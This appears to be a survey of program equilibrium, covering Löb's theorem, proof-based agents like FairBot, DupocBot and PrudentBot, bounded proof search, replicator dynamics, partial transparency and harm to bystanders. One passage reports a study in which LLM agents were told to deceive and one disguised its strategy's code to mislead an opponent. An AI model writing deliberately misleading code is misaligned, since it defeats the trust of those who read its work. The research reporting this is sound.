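Mathematicians generally take PA to be *sound*, which means that everything it proves is true. If it is, then "□P implies P" is true for every statement P. However, Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves "□P implies P" only in the trivial case where it proves P itself. This result is called *Löb's theorem*. When P is a contradiction, "□P implies P" is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

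The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that PA proves that □P implies P. It uses a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then P". L can refer to itself in much the same way as Howard's program contains its own text.

1. Suppose L is provable. A computer can check the proof, and PA can reproduce any finished computation, so □L is provable too.
2. L says that □L implies P. If L and □L are both provable, so is P. Hence □L implies □P.
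3. By assumption, □P implies P. Hence □L implies P.
4. This is exactly what L says, so the argument up to here proves L.
5. Since L is provable, □L is true, and step 3 gives P.

PA can carry out every step, so it proves P. Löb's theorem therefore lets us prove a statement in an unusual way, by proving that the statement would be true if it had a proof.

### Two FairBots

Suppose two FairBots have different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues derive the outcome as follows:

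1. □B implies A, and □A implies B. This is how the two programs are defined.
2. If □A and □B are both true, then A and B are both true. This follows from step 1.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B.
4. So □(A and B) implies (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate. The derivation uses no fact about the programs except step 1, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include some common system strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which one system assumes that PA is consistent and the other assumes that it isn't.

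Two FairBots cooperate with each other because Löb's theorem shows that each can prove the other will cooperate. They would both defect if they found no proof, but whether a proof exists is a matter of fact, so mutual defection is not a second possible outcome. Reflective oracles, by contrast, leave some self-fulfilling predictions open. More generally, Barasz and colleagues study *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what can be proved about how their opponents act towards them and towards simpler modal agents. The definitions of any two modal agents determine how they act against each other, and two of the researchers wrote a program that computes the result.

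The theory predicts that the players will cooperate if both submit FairBot, but not that they will submit it, because a pair of programs that always defect is also a program equilibrium.

### PrudentBot

FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because PA would have to prove something false. However, it does cooperate with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, a judgement that also matters for how such programs would treat the powerless. They propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

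- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 rules out this inconsistency, so it can prove that FairBot finds no proof of DefectBot's cooperation and therefore defects.

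PA can verify that PA+1 has such a proof. When PrudentBot faces FairBot, only the first condition remains, so PrudentBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that FairBot will. As with two FairBots, Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. PA+1 can prove in the same way that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots also cooperate.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself.

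In the running game, the four programs receive these payoffs against each other:

| Payoff to | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can do as well as PrudentBot without checking how its opponent treats DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts towards it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, as CooperateBot does. Because the agent has the same information about both, it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

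PrudentBot gets the highest payoff in every column of the table, but no program can do best against all opponents, because for any program X, some opponent cooperates with every program except X. Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't help much. If two modal agents ever act differently against a modal agent, some other modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such an opponent to arise naturally, but they have no formal criterion that would exclude it.

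They also say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

### A limited proof budget

No one could actually run FairBot, because no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. A realistic version must stop searching at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every text of up to k symbols, where k is its proof budget. It cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

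DupocBot can't be exploited at any budget. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. An opponent can therefore get at most 2 from it in the running game. If two DupocBots cooperate, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

To cooperate, each program seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on forever, which wouldn't fit within any budget. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

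The answer follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem in Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let P(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the formal system proves that, for every k above some value, if P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then P(k) is true. Then for every sufficiently large k, P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

Let P(k) be the statement that two DupocBots with budget k cooperate. If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P(k) true. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists once k is large enough, so both cooperate.

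The proof avoids the regress because it doesn't trace each program's search through the other's. It uses only a self-referring sentence like L and the fact that a search would succeed if a short enough proof existed. The proof has almost the same form for every budget k, and its length depends on k mainly through the digits needed to write k out. One trillion has only 40 binary digits, so k grows far faster than the length of the proof.

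Critch announced the theorem in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, and concluded there that the strange behaviour of programs like FairBot does not result from infinite computing resources.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the budget required. A DupocBot with a budget of ten symbols defects against everyone, because even an obvious fact about its opponent takes more than ten symbols to prove. Checking texts in alphabetical order is also infeasible, since 100 printable characters can form 10²⁰⁰ texts of length 100. But the theorem holds for any search order, so Critch and colleagues suggest trying likely proofs first. If both programs started with the proof of mutual cooperation, they would cooperate almost immediately.

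### The program that looks nicer

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DupocBot's default. It defects only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect against it. If the proof system is sound, CupodBot never defects against a cooperator. It seems more generous than DupocBot, so one might expect two CupodBots to cooperate easily.

Critch and colleagues show that two CupodBots defect against each other when their proof budget, k, is large. If there is a proof within the budget that both defect, both find it and defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. In both cases, the programs take the action for which they require a proof, because a proof that they will take it causes them to take it.

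This result suggests that two organizations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records, each may correctly conclude that the other is about to defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that expect to become more transparent should first adopt policies closer to DupocBot's. They imagine two such institutions signing a document, without threats or penalties, stating that each is ready to cooperate and will do so once it knows that the other will. As before, applying the result to institutions relies on a loose analogy between bylaws and code.

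DupocBot also requires its opponent's cooperation to be *legible*, meaning that DupocBot can verify it within its budget. It defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated to analyse. However, it cooperates with any opponent that reliably rewards legible cooperation, whatever else that opponent does.

A related program, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. With large search budgets, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with another CIMCIC, even though each CIMCIC will cooperate only if the other does.

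Cooperation by proof also works when programs cooperate only with some probability. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is 0.9 and the budget is large, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

### Swapping the two actions

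Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and that CupodBot would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. But the formal system might not treat the two actions alike. A proof about cooperation could be slightly shorter than the matching proof about defection, and so fit within the length limit when the other did not.

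In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by specifying a system in full. Earlier work had assumed only that the system was PA or an extension of it and could write and check proofs efficiently. Theirs consists of PA, a symbol for each of the two actions, and an axiom which says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then takes four steps:

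1. Take any proof in the system and swap the two action symbols throughout. The result is a valid proof of the swapped statement, and it has the same length.
2. Swapping the actions in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot.
3. So whatever DupocBot does against CupodBot, CupodBot does the opposite against DupocBot.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

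Step 1 needs care because proofs refer to programs by number, and swapping the action symbols doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give programs names that contain the action symbols, so that swapping the symbols in DupocBot's name produces CupodBot's.

The result holds at every budget, because swapping never changes the length of a proof. It has only been proved for this symmetrical system, though, and the argument wouldn't work unchanged in a system that favoured one action. In the running game, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program finds its proof within the budget.

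For large budgets, two CupodBots get 0 each, and either player could get 3 by submitting DupocBot instead, so two CupodBots are not a program equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over two months. More than half of the lines are devoted to proving that if a statement has a short proof, the system can prove, in not too many symbols, that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the number of symbols needed grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

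### An example that was wrong

The work on the new system also exposed an error in what Critch and colleagues had written about DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection", a program that tries to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They asked, as an easy exercise, what DIMCID does against CooperateBot, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

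In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true. A proof that DIMCID defects could therefore be extended, with a few more symbols, into a proof of the statement it searches for, and finding that proof would make it defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID defects, whatever its opponent does. Critch's blog post reports that a program called IndignationBot likewise defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

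CIMCIC also relies on an "if" statement, but it avoids this problem. If there were a proof within its budget that it defects, a few more symbols would again extend that proof into one that leads CIMCIC to cooperate. The original proof would then have established something false, which can't happen in a sound system.

The correction also settles another of the 2022 paper's open problems. DupocBot must defect against DIMCID, since DIMCID defects. The known results for large budgets in the running game follow, with the left program's payoff first.

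| | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | undecided | 0, 0 |
| **CIMCIC** | 2, 2 | undecided | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **DIMCID** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### Proving that a search fails

The undecided entry in the table depends on a difficulty that affects many pairs of programs. A program may act as it does only because its search for a proof failed, and its opponent may then have to prove that the search failed.

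Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot itself. Against DupocBot, it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, but this requires a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing.

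Such a proof isn't always possible. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same budget, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and the program would have found it. Some failures therefore take more symbols to prove than the search allowed.

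Whether this is true of CupodTrollBot's failure depends on an open question about consistency. If the system could derive a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, it could use it to prove anything, and no search with budget k would fail. A proof that the search fails therefore also proves that the system has no contradiction of roughly that length. For any length n, the system can prove that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols, since there are only finitely many texts to check. But nobody knows how long the shortest such proof is. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it must have at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε, which doesn't rule out a proof of about n symbols.

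DupocBot could find the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot only if there were a consistency proof of about the same length. If it found the proof, the two programs would cooperate. If the proof is too long, DupocBot defects and gets a payoff of 3. Duclaux and colleagues study 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself. Of these, 69 have a definite result and nine depend on questions of this kind. The pairing of CupodBot and CIMCIC depends on two such questions, and the answers could lead to mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or cooperation by CupodBot alone.

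A limited budget affects PrudentBot most. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a limited-budget version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. To cooperate with DupocBot, this version has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails. The original PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this. With a limited budget, a stronger system doesn't help, and the only alternative is a larger budget. If the necessary proofs fit within the budget, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC and itself. If they don't, it defects against all fourteen programs in the test, including a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that the proofs don't fit, and repeat their analysis assuming that they do.

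### Do different cooperators cooperate?

Two players who want to cooperate may choose different programs, so they can't rely on programs that check whether their texts match. In his 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld examined the alternatives: DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and his own simulation-based program, which with probability ε cooperates without running the simulation. He found that, under mild conditions on their settings, any two of these programs cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium.

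DupocBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. And if DupocBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program does too, whether or not it runs the simulation. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would therefore make that program cooperate, so by Löb's theorem, it does. CIMCIC also cooperates with Oesterheld's program. This doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the definition of Oesterheld's program directly implies that it cooperates if CIMCIC does, which is what CIMCIC has to prove in order to cooperate.

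Oesterheld's program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it fails PrudentBot's test if the test requires certain defection against DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes the test to require a proof only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.01 and θ is 0.9, the two programs cooperate. If θ is 0.995 instead, PrudentBot defects, and Oesterheld's program cooperates only 1% of the time.

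Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on the length of proofs. This makes little difference for DupocBot and CIMCIC, since Critch and colleagues proved that these agents cooperate when the limits are large. But it could matter a lot for PrudentBot, which might not cooperate even with itself when proof length is limited.

These programs are compatible partly because the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious outcome to aim for. In a game with several good outcomes, each player could submit a program that requires proof of that player's preferred outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot then turn the original game into one of coordination or bargaining, and give no guidance on resolving it.

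## Which outcome is selected when programs can see each other

Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium when programs read each other's code, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual defection is always one too, however much or little the programs learn about each other. Something other than how much they learn must therefore determine which equilibrium the players reach.

### When players want different outcomes

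Players who want to cooperate must also agree on terms. The four robust programs that Oesterheld compared cooperate with one another, but they all aim for the same outcome, in which both players always cooperate. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time if it can prove that its opponent always cooperates, and otherwise defects. If player 2 accepts these terms, player 1 gets 2.4 and player 2 gets 0.8. But if player 2 submits the same kind of program, both get 0, because neither program always cooperates and so neither can prove that the other does. Rewriting the code wouldn't help unless the players agreed on terms.

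In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) illustrate the problem with two AI assistants that choose a meeting time for their owners. If both assistants choose slot 1, the owners get payoffs of 3 and 1. Slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

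Each owner may expect the other to submit a program that proposes that other owner's favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never gives way. The best response is a program that never gives way. If both owners reason like this, one assistant chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and they don't meet. Each owner has chosen the best program given its beliefs, but the beliefs are wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a *subjective equilibrium*. They use this standard, which is weaker than Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium would assume that the players had already solved the coordination problem.

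A partial remedy is to let programs renegotiate. Each player adds a rule to its program that specifies a better outcome to use if the original programs would produce an inefficient one. If both rules specify the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have. If both rules specify slot 3, both owners get 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind never lowers a player's expected payoff, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Such a player need not fear that adding the rule will weaken its bargaining position. Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the scheduling example. The method can't guarantee more than that, so it guarantees nothing useful in the running game, where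 one efficient outcome gives −1 to a player who cooperates alone.

### Replicator dynamics

One way to study which equilibrium players reach is to imagine a large population in which programs meet at random and the successful ones spread. In *replicator dynamics*, the share xᵢ of the population that uses program i changes at the rate

xᵢ × (average payoff of program i − average payoff of the population).

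Programs that do better than average become more common, and a program that nobody uses stays unused. The members of the population don't have to reason about the game.

Suppose a population contains only DupocBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and DefectBot, which always defects. DupocBot gets 2 against itself and 0 against DefectBot, so if its share of the population is x, its average payoff is 2x. DefectBot always gets 0. DupocBot's share therefore grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x), which is positive but very small when DupocBot is rare. DupocBot takes about 50 units of time to reach half the population when it starts at 1%, and about 500,000 when it starts at one in a million.

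### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues applied these dynamics to a library of eight programs, using the payoffs of the running game. Three of the programs, DBot, OBot and EBot, come from a 2013 tournament.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If its opponent defects against DefectBot |
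| OBot | If its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If its opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with either CooperateBot or a program that copies its opponent |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect |

They first worked out what every pair of programs does, then found all the equilibria in which players choose from this library, possibly at random. All of these equilibria can be made by mixing 21 *extreme* ones, which fall into three groups.

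| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, which keeps exploiters from profiting. For example, against a mixture of CooperateBot and DupocBot, DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, so it averages more than 2 only if CooperateBot makes up over two-thirds of the mixture. TitForTatBot needs the same protection against OBot, which gets 3 from TitForTatBot.

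Duclaux and colleagues then simulated 1,000 populations with starting shares drawn uniformly at random. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived, and in eight, only DupocBot did. These three programs get a payoff of 2 from one another, so once the other programs have gone, the dynamics no longer favour any of them.

No population settled at the partially cooperative equilibrium, which is fragile because a small group of DupocBots would spread through it. In the published outcomes, DupocBot averages 1.5 against that mixture, the same as the programs already in it. But DupocBot gets 2 against a copy of itself, while the mixture averages only 0.83 against DupocBot.

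### How much depends on the library

Full cooperation was almost as common in the other libraries that Duclaux and colleagues tried. Removing CupodBot made no difference. They then added two "troll" programs to the original eight, each of which cooperates with every program except a specific one. With these ten, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. In some runs DupocBot became so rare that it could recover only extremely slowly, and 23 populations were still at full defection after a billion units of time. Adding two more proof-based programs, including the cooperative CIMCIC, brought the figure back to 100%.

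The results also depend on the default assumption that a proof that a search failed doesn't fit within the budget. DupocBot therefore defects against DBot and EBot and gets a payoff of 3. Under the opposite assumption, both programs cooperate in these pairings, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation, while the rest remain at full defection.

None of the libraries leaves out DupocBot, and this matters more. Without it, the other seven programs have no fully cooperative equilibrium, as the published outcomes imply:

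1. Two CupodBots defect against each other, so at least one player would have to avoid CupodBot.
2. That player couldn't use OBot, which in this library cooperates only with CooperateBot. Its opponent would always have to submit CooperateBot, and the player could then gain by switching to DefectBot.
3. The player could therefore use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot. OBot gets 2 from the first of these and 3 from each of the others, so the opponent would gain by switching to OBot. If the player used only CooperateBot, the opponent would gain by switching to DefectBot.

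The libraries also contain no program that insists on an unequal split, so the experiments don't test the bargaining problem. They are strong evidence that selection favours cooperation once a program like DupocBot is reasonably common, but much weaker evidence about whether agents that can read each other's code would adopt such a program.

### Partial transparency

In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It considers each candidate separately and cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, called the program's *caution*. If α is 0.8, the program must be at least 80% sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. This version of DupocBot can be exploited, because a defector may look enough like a cooperator for it to cooperate.

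Transparency can help only if it reveals something about behaviour. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player chooses. Suppose both players have undetectable deviations and their programs cooperate. Player 1 can switch to a lookalike that defects. Player 2's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and player 1 gains 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

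Duclaux and colleagues prove in general that if neither player randomizes and both have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game. Undetectable deviations can exist even when the players reveal a great deal about their programs. For example, if a player can observe an opponent's program only on a set of test cases, the opponent can submit a program that passes every test and defects in the real game.

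To measure the effect of transparency, Duclaux and colleagues gave higher probabilities to candidates that resembled the real opponent. They judged resemblance by how programs acted against the rest of the library in one version, and by the programs' code in the other. The transparency level t is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives the lowest t at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

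| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Similar code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

These thresholds also determined which equilibrium the populations reached. With information about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, and no population cooperated. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. The programs were still quite uncertain at that point, about as uncertain as if they had narrowed the eight candidates down to three equally likely ones.

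Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of transparency in the version based on behaviour, where populations cycled among several programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

The jump from no cooperation to full cooperation results partly from the model's design. Each program changes its action abruptly when a probability passes α, and all the programs have the same α. When Duclaux and colleagues averaged over the six levels of caution, cooperation rose in six steps. Under the opposite assumption about long proofs, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency increases. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency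 helps in general, because it can change what programs do as well as what they can detect.

### Strategies in plain language

Real agents may be easier to describe in words than in code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament between nine strategies written in natural language. In each round, one player either splits a sum of money equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and decides which choice the first player's strategy requires. Every pair plays in both roles, so their two decisions together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sharing benefits the recipient about five times as much as it costs the giver, compared with three times in the running game.

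Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, won. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. Mirror received a share in eight of its nine rounds as recipient, the unconditional sharer in five, and the unconditional taker in one. But seven of the nine strategies were conditional, so the taker had few strategies to exploit. It would have done better among more unconditional sharers.

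Mirror's rule doesn't determine what it does against a copy of itself, because both copies follow the rule whether they both share or both take. Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots cooperate, but here the language model acting as judge chose sharing, based on its reading of the strategies.

### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had two agents, both using the language model Kimi-K2, write Python programs that played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and could read each other's code during play. Each agent then saw the results and its opponent's code and wrote a new program, for ten generations in all. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponent where that would help. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and repeated the experiment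 with the *Coin Game*, in which players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense.

All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. A second language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs and found the most attempts at exploitation among the deceptive agents, which were also the only ones that often wrote code designed mainly to mislead. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned to search one move ahead while disguising the search as a simpler rule, so an opponent that could read the program might still misunderstand it.

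Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three types. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over from every starting mix. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which type prevailed.

It is hard to tell how much transparency contributed to cooperation in this study, because there was no comparison with agents that couldn't see code. The game was also repeated, so programs could respond to past moves without reading any code. The agents' programs analysed their opponent's code much less after the first generation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play.

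In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, and suggested cooperating at first. The two agents wrote their code independently, so exact copies were unlikely. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. This shows that language models can write compatible cooperative programs without coordinating on the text. But because the agents were instructed to write such programs, the result doesn't show what they would have chosen on their own.

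### Learning by small adjustments

Modern AI systems learn by gradually adjusting numbers called parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a version of the program game that works this way. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and θⱼ is the other player's number.

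The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, neither responds. Each player repeatedly adjusts its parameter in whichever direction increases its own payoff.

Suppose both players of the running game start at 0, so each cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises its number slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises by some amount d, and player 2's rises by γd. On average, player 1 loses d from its own extra cooperation and gains 3γd from player 2's. Player 1 benefits if γ is above 1/3, and the players drift towards cooperation. If γ is below 1/3, they drift towards defection. This threshold was also the lowest discount factor at which threats sustain cooperation in the repeated game. In both cases, a player gives up 1 in return for 3 multiplied by either γ or the discount factor.

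Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold for any symmetric game with two players and two actions. In simulations of four such games, the switch to cooperation occurred close to the predicted value.

Players can drift towards cooperation even when it isn't an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues tested whether full cooperation was an equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 3/7. It passed at γ = 1.5 but failed at γ = 0.7, where a player could gain about 1 by making a large change to its number. The same happens in the running game when both numbers are 5 and γ is 0.7. Each player gets about 2, but a player that switches to −4.25 gets about 2.33, because it cooperates only 32% of the time while the other still cooperates 88% of the time. A player making small adjustments would never find this deviation, but an idealized agent would.

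The players in these simulations can't choose the coupling. Todorov and colleagues also ran a version in which the players learn it with a small neural network. When the coupling started at 1.5, they did as well as players with the coupling fixed at 1.5. When they started with no response to either parameter, they did not reliably learn to cooperate, although the network was capable of it.

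## What the models imply for bystanders

Players may cooperate because they fear retaliation or because their programs can prove things about each other. In the running example with a bystander, cooperation for either reason gives each player 2 instead of 0 and the bystander −6 instead of 0. The bystander's loss doesn't discourage the players because equilibrium is defined only in terms of the players' own payoffs.

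### An argument from the definitions

The argument has three premises:

1. A bystander's welfare enters a model only through the function w, which is separate from the players' payoffs.
2. Whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium depends only on comparing each player's payoff with what that player would get by changing its own strategy.
3. Changing w changes neither the players' payoffs nor what they can do or observe.

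So no change to w, however drastic, adds or removes an equilibrium. This follows directly from the definitions. It also holds for approximate equilibria and for equilibria in which players would carry out their threats, because these only involve more comparisons of the same kind.

For threat-backed cooperation, Sivachandran and Paleja use a condition that the economist Dilip Abreu proved. A player must gain no more from deviating than it then loses through punishment. In the running game, this again requires δ to be at least 1/3, whether each cooperative act reduces the bystander's payoff by 3 or 3 million.

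Learning players maximize the expected discounted total of their own payoffs, which don't include anyone else's welfare. The bystander could still influence them as a source of information. Suppose the players can't see each other's actions but can count the dead fish downstream. A player who has cooperated and finds fewer dead fish than expected can conclude that the other defected. Visible harm may then help the players enforce their cooperation. The third premise excludes this possibility by holding the players' observations fixed. It also doesn't arise in the running game, because each player can work out the other's action from its own payoff.

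In a program game, payoffs matter only when players decide which programs to submit. After that, DupocBot acts on a proof about its opponent's action, so even the players' own payoffs don't affect what it does. A player could submit a program that refuses to cooperate when cooperating would harm a bystander, but against DupocBot in the river example, that player would get 0 instead of 2.

Agents might also cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose an agent in the running game believes there is a probability c that the other agent will make the same choice it does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3c − 1 and defecting has one of 3(1 − c), so the agent cooperates if c is above 2/3. This calculation also leaves out the bystander's welfare. And since the bystander makes no choice, an agent's own choice can't be evidence about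 what the bystander will do.

The argument concerns which equilibria exist, and a bystander may fare much better in some of them than in others. A player with two options that are equally good for it could also pick the one that is better for the bystander, but nothing in the models gives it a reason to do so.

### Help and harm by accident

Let each cooperative act change the bystander's welfare by k. In the river example, k is −3. For the neighbours of military rivals who limit their weapons budgets, k may be positive. Compared with mutual defection, mutual cooperation has the following effects.

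| k | Both players together | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

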